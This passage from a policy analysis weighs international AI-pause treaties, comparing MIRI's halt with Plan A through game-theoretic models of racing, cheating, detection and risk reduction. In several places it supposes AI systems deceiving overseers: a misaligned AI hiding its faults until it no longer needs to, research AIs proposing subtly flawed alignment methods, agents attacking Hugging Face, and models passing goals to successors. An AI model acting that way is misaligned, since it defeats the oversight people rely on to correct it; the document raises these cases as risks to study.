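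MIRI's halt would create less overhang because it restricts both algorithms and better chips. Some overhang would remain because the draft lets existing chips stay in use, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country might therefore break out quickly. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding could take a decade or more, but people would lose much of the AI they already use.

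MIRI's rule is also easier to keep, because governments would only have to agree that nobody may train a stronger model. Under Plan A, they would repeatedly have to decide which stronger models were safe enough. The story includes a dispute over one such decision. In 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning while people use it. Chinese regulators approve, American regulators want a ban, and the two presidents shout at each other over the phone until China gives way.

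*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that this is not a procedure. Countries sign agreements partly to avoid settling every dispute by threats, and they might refuse to put their data centres at a rival's mercy without knowing how disputes would end. One of Plan A's authors replied that even this loose arrangement would be better than the present race, and invited critics to suggest a better one. MIRI's draft does have a procedure. The United States and China must both agree before the main rules can change, and the ban stays in place if they can't. Deadlock would be much more dangerous under Plan A, where one country might already be using the technique that the other wanted to ban.

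### Should AI become more capable during the agreement?

Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers working alone could solve alignment even in ten years, and MIRI is no more optimistic. Kokotajlo therefore wants help from AI that is as good as the best people. He imagines a billion such systems thinking a hundred times faster than humans, which would do 100 billion person-years of thinking every year. MIRI, however, thinks that AI able to do the hardest alignment research would already be too dangerous to build.

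Plan A depends on AI that is capable enough to solve the problem but weak enough to contain. Nobody has shown that such a level of ability exists. Anthropic's AI agents did well on a safety problem that had a score, but no score can measure whether a superintelligence would stay loyal. Kokotajlo himself warns that a clever, misaligned AI might hide its faults until it no longer needed to. The AIs doing the research in Plan A could do the same. Guards and slow connections might stop them from escaping, but would not reveal a subtle flaw in the alignment method they proposed. Mathematical proofs would be very useful because people can check a proof without trusting its author, though they would still need to be sure that it proved the right thing.

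Stronger AI would also make the agreement harder to police. Scher and colleagues want to halt development before anyone trains a system that could cause a catastrophe or automate AI research. Once such a system existed, governments would have to monitor how people used AI as well as how companies trained it. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that Plan A's monitoring would expose most AI use to governments when nearly all business and politics depended on AI. The author who replied said the plan could still work if much more AI use were private, and that surveillance would be a greater danger if a few companies and governments raced ahead in secret.

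The best argument for letting capability rise under Plan A is that the treaty might collapse. Lifland compares two agreements that both fail after three years. Under a complete halt, researchers would have gained three years with the models they already had. Under Plan A, stronger AI would have helped with alignment research and perhaps improved political decisions. But this advantage depends on regulators never approving a model they can't contain, and Lifland concedes that such a mistake is more likely under Plan A. So a country should prefer Plan A to MIRI's halt only if it trusts its regulators more than it trusts the treaty to last.

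### Which plan has the better way out?

Plan A has the more detailed ending, but it works only if AI helps researchers solve alignment. If it doesn't, the pause that began in 2035 can continue indefinitely. The world would then be in the long halt that Plan A predicts would be unstable, with far more capable AI and much more compute available for a race than under MIRI's draft.

MIRI's preferred exit from a halt, making people smarter, avoids trusting AI with the problem, but it depends on progress in biotechnology that may not come. In the discussion of Plan A's announcement, one of its authors argued that smarter people might build superintelligence faster, and thought it very unlikely that humanity as a whole would become much more intelligent even within 60 years. MIRI's plan might need only a small group of exceptional researchers, but everyone else would still have to maintain the ban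 until that group succeeded, and then accept its judgment.

Scher and colleagues would also consider lifting the restrictions if alignment researchers had years of successes and experts agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence. Development could then resume cautiously under international supervision, much as it does in Plan A. Plan A describes a complete shutdown as a serious proposal that might even be better than its own. Its preferred version of a shutdown would halt progress for at least three to five years and then raise capability slowly. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether governments should allow expert-level AI before researchers have much better evidence that they can control it.

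### What one or two years would achieve

MIRI expects a delay of one or two years to add little safety by itself. In a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher called it "pretty dangerous" to rely on plans that leave a couple of months to solve every safety problem. If five years might not be enough, two would presumably help less. But MIRI's concession about five years suggests that a shorter pause could do some good if it applied everywhere.

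MIRI sees a short treaty as useful mainly as preparation for a long one. It suggests that the United States and China begin by tracking chips at home and warning each other about major training runs. They would then test inspection methods together before agreeing to firm limits. A two-year treaty could get much of this done, so governments that wanted a longer halt would not have to start from nothing.

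Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that solving alignment would probably take more than a year. He expects developers to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, and sometimes to restart a training run with a different design. Safety measures would also add delays, much as seat belts and airbags add to the cost of a car.

A one-year treaty would last about as long as the halt that begins Plan A. Governments could use the year to install monitoring equipment and negotiate the next stage. If the agreement then ended, researchers would have had an extra year with existing models, but none of the help from expert-level AI on which Kokotajlo bases most of his hope.

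## The case against relying on international politics

A treaty of any length needs governments to sign it and then keep to it. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (April 2026), Yudkowsky argued that only an enforced international ban could stop superintelligence. A critic who shares his fear of extinction replied that a ban would fail too, because powerful countries break agreements that get in their way.

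The critic worries that a government would sign the treaty and then cheat. This differs from the common objection that America would stop while China raced ahead. As *Every Debate On Pausing AI* points out, almost nobody wants a one-sided pause.

### Would powerful countries keep their promises?

No court can enforce a treaty against a nuclear-armed country the way courts enforce contracts against companies. Sceptics point out that North Korea built nuclear weapons after signing the treaty against them, that the Soviet Union ran a huge bioweapons programme after promising not to, and that Russia invaded Ukraine despite the assurances it gave in 1994. They conclude that treaties restrain only countries that had little desire to do what the treaty forbids.

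Defenders of treaties reply that a treaty can slow a country down even if the country eventually breaks it. Police also fail to enforce many national laws, and few people conclude that law is useless. Yudkowsky agrees that many treaties have no enforcement behind them, and wants this one backed by force. So the disagreement is mostly about whether governments would want to enforce a ban, which depends on what they expect AI to do for them.

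### A race that leaders expect to win

During the Cold War, American and Soviet leaders both expected to lose a nuclear war. A first strike would not have prevented retaliation, and scientists warned that even a limited exchange might cool the planet. Sceptics think this fear kept the peace and treaties had little to do with it. They expect leaders to see AI differently, because the first country to build superintelligence might be able to prevent any retaliation.

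*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes two versions of this argument before disputing them. Hunter Ash points out that a country can own nuclear weapons without firing them, so it can wait and retaliate if attacked. Ash argues that if superintelligence is as dangerous as its critics believe, building it is the same as using it, and a country that had kept its promise not to build it would have no means to retaliate. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that any government worried enough to want a treaty would also realise that falling months behind could mean falling behind for good.

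AI also makes money, unlike nuclear weapons. A government that limits AI gives up medicines, software and economic growth as well as a weapon. American politicians of both parties already talk about a race with China. A Lawfare article quotes the Republican senator Ted Cruz, who wants to beat China by innovating faster, and the Democrat Chuck Schumer, who warned that "if America falls behind China on AI, we will fall behind everywhere". The article rejects the idea of a race that must be won at all costs, but the quotations are good evidence that powerful people believe it.

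Whether a country should want to win depends on how dangerous the prize is. Carlsmith's comparison with a stag hunt showed that two countries may each prefer to go slowly if the other does. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* works out when this is true. Suppose a country's rival has paused. If the country races, it has a probability *q* of losing control and killing everyone, and otherwise it wins. Call the value of winning *W* and the harm of extinction *D*, and count a mutual pause as zero. Racing is better than pausing only if

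(1 − *q*) × *W* > *q* × *D*.

The country should therefore prefer a mutual pause once *q* is higher than *W* / (*W* + *D*). If extinction is as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50%. Ash similarly says that deterrence would need a risk of doom well above 50%. If extinction is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%, and both Amodei and Musk have publicly put the risk at 10% or more. The harm of losing the race does not appear in the formula, though it makes a country more afraid of trusting a rival that might be lying.

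Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a similar conclusion with a model that also includes the size of a country's lead and how much the winner gains over the loser. Each country can pause or can race with a 15% risk of catastrophe. If the countries are evenly matched and the winner takes everything, their formulas with one choice of settings give these results:

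- If losing control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good, both countries race.
- Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, each country pauses if it trusts the other to pause, and races if it doesn't.
- Above about 8.9 times, each country pauses whatever the other does.

When one country is well ahead, a fourth outcome is possible, called subversion, which treaty sceptics fear most. The leader pauses because it has little to gain from taking risks, while the follower races because it sees its only chance to overtake.

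The model favors a pause because it assumes that a country that pauses and then wins faces no danger. If the pause made superintelligence only slightly safer, countries would gain less by cooperating. But both models show that competition between countries does not by itself make a treaty irrational.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, which is the usual reason for racing to build it, then a race makes war between great powers more likely, as well as loss of control. A government that expected to lose everything once its rival built superintelligence would have a strong reason to attack first.

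### Leaders who do not believe in the danger

These calculations favor a treaty only if leaders believe the risk is high, so MIRI aims to persuade them that it is. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a government that understood the threat would want to join a ban and help enforce it, because its leaders don't want to die. It concedes that a reckless government might go ahead if it saw a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. By the formula above, leaders with those beliefs would race unless they considered extinction at least 19 times as bad as winning was good.

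Sceptics expect many leaders to put the risk at 5% or lower, because experts disagree. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared computing's highest award, but Hinton and Bengio think AI could cause human extinction and LeCun does not. One critic compares this to the early debate over climate change, and complains that most governments took little substantive action even after scientists agreed. Evidence about the climate built up over time, but the evidence that convinced everyone about superintelligence might be the catastrophe itself. Governments negotiated limits on nuclear weapons only after Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown what the weapons could do.

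But climate change may be a poor guide, because few scientists expect it to cause extinction. Politicians can also act before scientists agree, and a serious accident or sudden mass unemployment might change their minds quickly. Roussel and colleagues believe opinion is already moving. They cite a 2025 poll in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe, and a 2023 declaration in which 28 countries raised concerns about catastrophic risks from frontier AI. But the Future of Life Institute, which published the poll, campaigns for a ban, and signing a declaration is far easier for a government than giving up a lead in AI. The evidence suggests that concern is growing, but not that leaders would accept large sacrifices.

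### Threats that rivals may not believe

The critic doubts that fear of punishment would make a government obey the treaty if it cared little about the danger. In recent years, governments have often made extreme threats, partly backed down and then declared success. A rival that has watched this happen may not believe a threat to bomb its data centres, especially if it has nuclear weapons and the threat would have to be repeated for years.

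MIRI's website cites the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent. The strike shows that governments sometimes use force to stop a dangerous technology. But Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate, so the strike is weak evidence of what America would do to China, or China to America.

The two countries do have a less violent threat, which is to start racing again. According to Gan, a country would carry it out if the strategic position it won back was worth more than the added cost and risk of catastrophe. In his invented example, the position is worth 1.2 points and the added cost and risk come to 0.8, so a rival should believe the threat.

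The threat to restart AI development if a rival cheats becomes less credible as fear of AI grows. A government that thought superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone would gain nothing by restarting, and its rivals would know that. It would have to threaten war instead, which helps explain why MIRI relies on military force. A government with a moderate fear of AI could still threaten to race, but it might care less about the treaty.

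Stronger enforcement also brings dangers. *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, an essay from the 2023 debate, argued that institutions powerful enough to enforce a worldwide pause would raise the risk of a permanent global tyranny. Yudkowsky replies that some people in the 1940s and 1950s thought only a world dictatorship could stop every country from getting nuclear weapons, and that they were wrong. An agency with a narrow mandate to inspect large data centres would not need much power over ordinary people. The worry would be more serious if dangerous AI ever ran on ordinary computers.

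### When cheating could end the game

Countries can cooperate without a court or a police force if they expect to keep dealing with each other. Suppose, for illustration, that cooperation is worth 1 point a year to each country. A country that cheats gains 4 extra points once, but the others never cooperate with it again. If it expects more than four further years of cooperation, it does better by keeping its promise. Game theorists call the general result the folk theorem.

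*Why I Think Pause is Impossible* argues that this reasoning fails for superintelligence. A country that cheats and gets far enough ahead might never be punished, because its rivals could no longer catch up and would have to give in. The essay calls this an absorbing state, a situation the players can never leave. The prospect of future cooperation then no longer deters cheating.

Cooperation doesn't need a game that lasts for ever. If an outside event had a 10% chance of ending the relationship each year, the countries in the example could still expect nine more years of cooperation on average, more than the four they need. The essay accepts that the folk theorem allows for random endings like this, but argues that a race to superintelligence ends when one player chooses to end it, and that player gains by doing so.

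But a country that starts cheating does not win on the first day. It has to train stronger systems and turn them into an advantage, and the others can stop it if they find out soon enough. Gan's model shows how good their detection would have to be. In his invented example, cooperation is worth 2.5 points to each country, an open race is worth 1, and a successful secret breakout is worth 3.2 to the cheat. If the others catch a cheat in time, everyone goes back to racing. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of getting caught in time reaches

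(3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1) ≈ 32%.

The required chance of detection rises with the value of winning. If a successful breakout were worth 10 points, inspectors would need to catch 83% of attempts. A prize valuable enough to end the game therefore requires very reliable, but not perfect, detection.

A 32% chance of detection works only as a deterrent. A government that misjudged the odds or didn't care about them would still succeed in 68% of breakout attempts. People who mainly fear a reckless leader should therefore want much better detection than Gan's example requires.

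Detecting a violation doesn't help if other countries have no time to respond. Gan finds that no amount of monitoring can deter cheating between two equally advanced countries if any lead is enough to win, because the cheater is ahead as soon as it starts. *Why I Think Pause is Impossible* adds that a secret project might look like safety research or ordinary software development until it succeeds, whereas everyone would know about a nuclear attack within minutes. How serious this problem is depends on whether inspectors can track the chips such a project would need.

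A lead also might not be decisive. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), James Fearon argues that advanced AI would not let a country safely destroy a rival's nuclear forces. Nobody could test such an attack in advance, and the rival could use decoys, move its weapons or disconnect them from computer networks. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, likewise think it is far from obvious that the winner of the race would dominate the losers. But Fearon is writing about AI that matches people across most tasks, and superintelligence might find methods that no human strategist has considered.

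A country that cheats on a pause and overtakes its rival may still not win. In one of Gan's simulations, a follower cheats throughout a three-year pause and gets ahead of its rival, which kept its promise. The rival then restarts and is still the first to build AI better than the top human experts, because the follower's research is much slower. The follower's cheating would be decisive only if a temporary lead were enough to win. But national leaders might attack to prevent a decisive lead that was never really possible. Karl Mueller, writing in the same collection, stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, whether or not they are right.

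*Why I Think Pause is Impossible* gives a second argument, which doesn't depend on knowing how likely a rival is to cheat. It assumes that each country tries to minimize its greatest possible regret, meaning the gap between the result it gets and the best result it could have got. A country that pauses while its rival cheats might permanently lose its independence, whereas one that cheats and gets caught might suffer sanctions or an airstrike but would probably recover. So the essay concludes that cheating is the rational choice.

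This comparison leaves out the chance that the cheat loses control of its own AI. Suppose winning scores 100, a stable pause 0, losing −100 and extinction −1,000. A country that pauses and loses would regret at most 200 points. A country that cheats and causes extinction when it could have had a stable pause would regret 1,000, so the same rule favours pausing. A commenter objected that a cheat could lose too, and the author replied that verification would be just as hard, because inspectors can't tell whether a rival is using its computers to study alignment or to break out. That may be true, but it doesn't show that cheating is always rational.

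Because a cheat could gain a decisive lead, countries cannot rely on punishing it afterwards and must be able to stop it before it wins. Cooperation is still possible, but good detection wouldn't guarantee it. In Gan's model, even when a pause is possible, two countries that each expect the other to race will both race.

### When a flawed treaty does more harm than good

The critic's most serious objection is that a flawed treaty would be worse than none, because the most cautious companies would obey it while an authoritarian government kept developing AI in secret. *Why I Think Pause is Impossible* similarly argues that the governments most willing to break a treaty are probably also the most willing to cut corners on safety.

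Whether this is right depends on three numbers. Let *p* be the chance that the treaty holds, *b* the number of percentage points by which it then lowers the risk of catastrophe, and *h* the number of points by which it raises the risk if it fails. The treaty lowers the risk on average if *p* × *b* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *h*, which means that

*p* > *h* / (*b* + *h*).

All the numbers in this table are invented.

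| If the treaty holds | If the treaty fails | The treaty lowers the risk if its chance of holding is |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points less risk | 10 points more risk | above 1/2 |
| 10 points less risk | 5 points more risk | above 1/3 |
| 10 points less risk | 30 points more risk | above 3/4 |
| 10 points less risk | 1 point less risk | anything at all |

Sceptics and supporters mainly disagree about *p* and *h*. Sceptics think a treaty would probably fail and that failure would put the worst governments in the lead, as in the third row. Carlsmith's argument that a leaky treaty could still provide a few useful years belongs in the last row. People who want a long halt also dispute *b*, because they doubt that a couple of years would make superintelligence much safer.

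The harm from a treaty's failure depends on how it fails. If a government openly withdraws, careful developers can restart at once, and researchers keep whatever they have learned. If a government cheats in secret, careful developers may stay paused while it overtakes them. Suppose a treaty has a 50% chance of holding and removing 10 points of risk, a 35% chance of collapsing openly after removing 2 points, and a 15% chance of a secret breakout that adds 10. On average, it lowers the risk by 4.2 points. With chances of 20%, 30% and 50% instead, it raises the risk by 2.4 points. Lifland's estimate of how likely an agreement is to fail within five years isn't enough to determine whether a treaty would lower the risk, because he doesn't separate these two kinds of failure.

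Supporters can also point out that secretive governments benefit from the present race. In Gan's model, the follower gets 81% of its early progress by learning from the leader. A pause by the leader therefore slows a secret breakout, although it doesn't prevent one.

The critic also fears failure because some futures could be worse than extinction. A cruel dictatorship with an obedient superintelligence might torture people indefinitely. A commenter asked what the critic would think of a treaty that made such a future 1 percentage point more likely but extinction 5 points less likely. The treaty would be worth signing unless the dictatorship was more than five times as bad as extinction. Some people think it would be, and they could reasonably reject a treaty that others would accept, even if everyone agreed on the probabilities.

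### What the sceptics would do instead

The critic admits to having no good solution and wants a much wider and more urgent search for one. This would probably mean a large increase in technical safety research, but such research can also make AI more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to give answers that people prefer, began partly as safety research. It also helped turn language models into popular products such as ChatGPT, which intensified the race. If funders supported any project labeled as safety research, they might speed up the development they feared.

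Funders could try to avoid this by favouring research that does less to improve the product, such as tests for hidden goals. Researchers would still need to finish this work before someone built superintelligence, and careless developers would still have to use the results. More safety research is therefore not really a substitute for a treaty that provides time. One supporter of treaties estimates that technical safety research has received 10 to 50 times as much money as policy and advocacy, so international agreements may look hopeless partly because few people have worked on them.

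*Why I Think Pause is Impossible* tentatively suggests that the United States and China develop AI together, so that neither can win alone. The model by Roussel and colleagues gives this idea some support. In the model, two evenly matched countries can sustain a pause if losing control of AI is at least about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. That threshold falls to about 0.8 if the loser of the race gets 30% of what the winner gains. But joint development would give more people access to dangerous systems, and the United States would have to give up its lead.

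Other sceptics would leave the pace of AI alone and try to limit the damage. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to build defences against AI-enabled attacks and keep its options open, whatever course the technology takes. Such defences could help against a hostile government but might be useless against a superintelligence that nobody controlled. Sarah Kreps would even consider a faster race, provided it was more open, because she thinks the most dangerous time is the long period when governments must guess how far their rivals have got. Miles Brundage, writing in the same collection, replies that racing is itself the danger because it makes developers cut corners. Treaty inspections could also reduce the guesswork without speeding up the race.

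Some sceptics still want international rules, but narrower ones. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* proposes controlling AI's most dangerous uses, because knowledge that has already spread cannot be taken back. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe suggest that leading countries and companies form a cartel that requires military AI to look different from civilian AI, for example by using separate hardware. Otherwise, they think, inspectors could tell the two apart only by seeing a country's military and commercial secrets. Separating them might make war less likely, but a civilian company could still lose control of a superintelligence.

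AI might eventually help governments trust each other. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes that governments use AI agents designed to refuse any order that would break a particular treaty. A government could still secretly use agents without this restriction, so its rivals would need a way to check which agents it was running.

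## How much safety a period of delay can buy

A treaty that holds makes people safer only if researchers use the time well. How much safer depends on what they can learn from existing AI models and on whether a halt in training delays dangerous AI by the full length of the halt. Sometimes a halt would hardly delay it at all.

### Learning from models that stand still

In 2023, Nora Belrose argued against a pause on the grounds that nobody gets a complex system right at the first attempt. Researchers have to try a method on a model, see what goes wrong and adjust it. A pause at that time would have limited them to GPT-4 and weaker models. Belrose thought developers could already align GPT-4 fairly well and had little more to learn from it. Without stronger models to test ideas on, Belrose argued, researchers would come to accept plausible but wrong theories.

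Belrose also doubted that alignment research could flourish by itself, because the same methods tend to improve both safety and capability. Chips would meanwhile improve, and on the trend Belrose used, the same money would buy 16 times as much computing power after ten years. If governments then lifted the pause all at once, AI might leap ahead too quickly for anyone to correct its faults one by one. After a two-year treaty, the same money would buy only about 1.7 times as much computing power, but companies could buy many more chips in that time, so the leap might still be large.

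How much researchers can learn during a pause depends on which models exist when it starts. In late 2026 they have models that misbehave in ways GPT-4 was too weak to attempt. They could spend a long time finding out why a swarm of AI agents attacked Hugging Face, and testing remedies, before they needed a stronger model. Some faults also take time to appear. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) notes that short tests can miss problems involving swarms, long tasks and memory, and suggests longer tests as models improve.

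But researchers could not have studied such a swarm in 2023, so Belrose was right that some problems become visible only in stronger models. That is probably still true, because nobody can observe how an AI behaves when it can defeat its overseers until such an AI exists. Belrose concluded that developers should keep advancing in small steps. MIRI accepts that studying today's models can't settle how such an AI would behave, but wants developers to stop because one of those steps could be fatal.

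A pause would also free people and chips for safety work. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a company that stops training frontier models and moves its researchers to alignment and product work instead of laying them off. Anthropic has started to make this kind of shift. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from the teams that advance its models to alignment and related projects.

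Even then, capability would probably still advance somewhat. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes leaving companies at most 5% of their compute for making models stronger. It assumes that the required safety research would advance capability as much as another 5% of compute would, which would double the resources going into capability.

### How fast safety research moves

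AI safety has no general measure of progress comparable to a score on a coding test. In Anthropic's experiment on supervising stronger models, AI agents did far better than two people, but the agents worked for much longer in total, so the results don't give a simple ratio of their speeds.

Even if AI greatly speeds up some of the work in a project, the whole project may speed up much less. Suppose AI does half of a safety team's work ten times as fast, while people do the other half at the old speed. The project then takes 55% of its original time, so during a two-year treaty the team could do about 3.6 years' worth of unaided research. Even if AI did its half instantly, the team could do no more than four years' worth. The work left to people might include choosing the problem and deciding whether a result would hold for a much stronger model.

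Experts differ about the next few years, but less than they first appear to. Amodei wrote in September that "even an extra year or two" before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong (quoted in Gould and Bostock, 2026, *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI [artificial superintelligence] by only 126 days*). Lifland writes for the AI Futures Project that researchers are more than a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with help from AI (2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

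Both could be right. If two years of work cut the risk of catastrophe from 50% to 20%, that would be a large reduction, but nobody could be confident that superintelligence was safe. Lifland and Amodei disagree mainly about the goal. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks very small, and Lifland thinks that making them that small would take many years of slowdown.

A delay improves safety only if companies change what they do during it. After AI companies temporarily slowed down in the summer of 2026, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the changes were a good first step. But he said companies needed to use the extra time to put serious preventative controls in place, which "still seem to be missing".

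### Turning safety knowledge into a lower risk

Gan's model shows how a given rate of learning would change the risk. It begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed this period lasts 18 months. At any moment, the danger per month is

(*h* + *k* × *v*) × e^(−*S*).

Here *h* is the danger of using a model at the present level of ability, *k* is the danger of each further step in ability, and *v* is the speed at which developers take those steps, which is zero during a pause. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge.

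Gan assumes that researchers at their usual level of effort add 0.086 units of knowledge a month, or about 1.03 a year. A year of research therefore multiplies the danger at every later stage by e^(−1.03), or about 0.36, which removes almost two thirds of it. A second year leaves about 13% of the original danger.

A year's pause reduces the probability of catastrophe by a smaller proportion than it reduces the total danger. Without a pause, the danger on the leader's side adds up to 1.39 over the whole period, which gives a probability of one minus e^(−1.39), or 75%. A year's pause cuts the later danger to 0.49, and the models already in use add about 0.02 during that year. The total is then 0.51, which gives a probability of 40%.

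That calculation treats the pause as if the world's stock of chips stopped growing and safety researchers carried on as before. In Gan's main results, which are more realistic in both respects, computing power doubles every six months, and the leading country moves the half of its compute that it would have spent on capability into safety research. This gives safety researchers eleven times as much compute, but they learn only about 2.2 times as fast, because in the model half of their usual learning needs no compute and the other half grows only with the square root of compute.

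The table shows the results when both countries keep the agreement. The finishing dates follow from Gan's equations. The probabilities cover both countries and assume that the danger ends everywhere once the first country finishes.

| Length of the pause | Month in which the leader finishes | Delay in finishing | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 18 | none | 80% |
| 12 months | 23.2 | 5.2 months | 27% |
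| 24 months | 30.5 | 12.5 months | 7% |
| 36 months | 39.6 | 21.6 months | 2.3% |

A two-year pause postpones the end of the period by only a little over a year. By the time training restarts, there is 16 times as much computing power, which makes research four times as fast, and the remaining work takes six and a half months instead of 18. This is the overhang that Belrose feared, though it comes mostly from there being more chips. The risk still falls steeply because researchers have learned so much by the time training restarts.

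The model probably understates the harm of a sprint. In the model, each step in capability is equally dangerous whether it takes a week or a year, except that researchers learn less in a week. If fast steps are more dangerous because people have less time to correct faults, a pause that ends abruptly would be worth less than the table suggests, and restarting training gradually would be safer.

Overhang matters more if AI would otherwise have developed slowly. Gan also tries a version in which the whole period takes 36 months at full speed. In that version, a 24-month pause in training leaves a 26% chance of catastrophe, compared with 87% for a race. The extra chips cut the remaining work from 36 months to about 17.5, so the pause delays the finish by less than six months.

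The results also depend heavily on what companies do with the chips they stop using for training. Gan compares two versions of a year-long pause by the leading country alone. If it gives all its computing power to customers, the probability of catastrophe falls from 80% to 71%. If it moves the power that would have trained stronger models into safety research, the probability falls to 29%. Under a treaty that only prohibited training, most of the possible benefit would therefore depend on how companies chose to use those chips.

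A treaty adds little to a one-year pause, because a pause by the leader alone gives nearly the same result (29%) as a mutual one (27%). But in this model a leader that pauses alone for more than a year loses its lead, so the main benefit of a treaty is that it makes a second and third year of pause possible, if neither side cheats.

### The country that finishes second

A two-year pause looks far less effective if both programmes run to completion and the country that finishes second can still cause a catastrophe. Under that assumption, the probability of catastrophe is 99% in a race and 79% with the pause, a reduction of 20 percentage points. If the first country to finish ends the danger for both, the pause reduces the probability by 73 points, to 7%.

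The difference arises because Gan assumes that the follower learns about safety at half the leader's usual rate and doesn't speed up during the pause. After two years, the follower has gained about 1.03 units of knowledge, as much as the leader would normally gain in one year. This cuts the danger it later poses to 36% of what it would have been. The leader has extra compute for safety, so it gains about 4.5 units and cuts its own danger to around 1%. Almost all the remaining danger comes from the follower and depends mostly on whether anyone stops it.

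The more hopeful assumption holds only if the first country to build AI that surpasses all human experts uses it to make everyone safe almost immediately. Gan's example is a "defensive intervention". The leading country might disable its rival's programme or build defences strong enough to contain whatever that programme produced. A rival with nuclear weapons might resist having its programme disabled, and nobody knows whether such strong defences are possible. The leading country's own AI would also have to be safe enough to trust with either task.

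The less hopeful assumption may be too pessimistic. It has the follower continue alone even after the leader has shown how to build such AI safely, but a follower that feared catastrophe would have good reason to copy the leader's methods. In Gan's model, after a year-long pause by the leader alone, the probability of catastrophe is 94% if both programmes run to completion. It falls to 62% if the follower learns about safety as fast as the leader normally does, and to 47% if the follower learns at its own slower rate but also adopts half of what the leader discovers.

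A treaty could require the follower to do as much safety research as the leader. Under the hopeful assumption, this would cut the risk remaining after a two-year pause from 6.7% to about 4%, a 39% reduction. The requirement would probably matter far more if both programmes ran to completion, because the follower's poor safety knowledge would then be the main problem. A short treaty may be more useful for spreading what the best researchers already know than for helping them get further ahead.

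### Where the rate of learning comes from

The rate of learning behind these figures is based on a guess about how far the risk would fall, so none of them is evidence that a year of delay would help so much. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project judged that by capping the risk from each company, the United States could reduce the 75% risk in their worked example to around 40% and still stay ahead of China. They stressed that they were very uncertain and gave the numbers only as an illustration.

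Gan assumed that a 12-month pause would achieve the same reduction, and then solved for the rate of learning that would bring the risk to 40%, which was 0.086 a month. Because the calculation assumes the 40% figure, it can't be evidence that a year of research would reduce the risk to that level. Gan describes the numbers as illustrative and says he assumed that the forecasters' judgment applies to a pause of this kind.

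Besides providing time, the forecasters' regime would make companies withdraw any model they caught trying to pass its own goals to its successor, until they had a good remedy. Companies would have reason to choose safer designs even if they cost more, and to pay for closer monitoring. Some of the fall from 75% to 40% comes from these measures, so a pause without them might achieve less.

If the forecasters had put the risk at 60% instead of 40%, the same equation would have given a learning rate of about 0.037 a month. A year of delay would then leave 64% of the later danger instead of 36%. Nobody has data that would rule out either figure.

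Gan also assumes that researchers learn equally fast at every level of AI capability, which sets aside Belrose's objection. If half of the later danger instead came from problems that researchers can't study until stronger models exist, a year's pause would lower the leader's risk from 75% to about 62%, rather than to 40%. However long the pause lasted, the risk would stay at or above 50% until developers cautiously restarted training. If most of the danger is of this kind, a pause at today's level of capability would help little, and how slowly developers proceed afterwards would matter more.

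The model still helps show which conditions matter. With the same rate of learning throughout, a two-year pause could leave a 7% or a 79% chance of catastrophe, depending on the second programme. A one-year pause by the leader could leave a 29% or a 71% chance, depending on how it used its chips. Negotiators could influence both the second programme and the leader's use of chips through the terms of a treaty, whatever the true rate of learning.

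### Six weeks without pretraining

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic mainly wanted time to improve the model's alignment and its security against theft. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

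The next day Lifland published an estimate that delaying this training run by six weeks would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, only about a seventeenth of the delay. He thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

One reason is that pretraining, in which a model learns to predict vast amounts of text, is only the first stage of building it. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model practises tasks and the training process rewards good results. This stage teaches models to write code and solve science problems, among other things (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). A company can keep improving its existing models this way while it waits to pretrain the next one. A reader of Amodei's announcement asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one generation of models and would have spent those weeks on the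 second stage anyway, but outsiders can't tell from the announcement.

The other reason is that Anthropic's researchers keep looking for better methods during the delay. If they find some in December, the run that starts in January can use them and produce a stronger model than the November run would have, so the company recovers most of the lost time. annawang gives this as a reason to delay the use of new models but let training continue.

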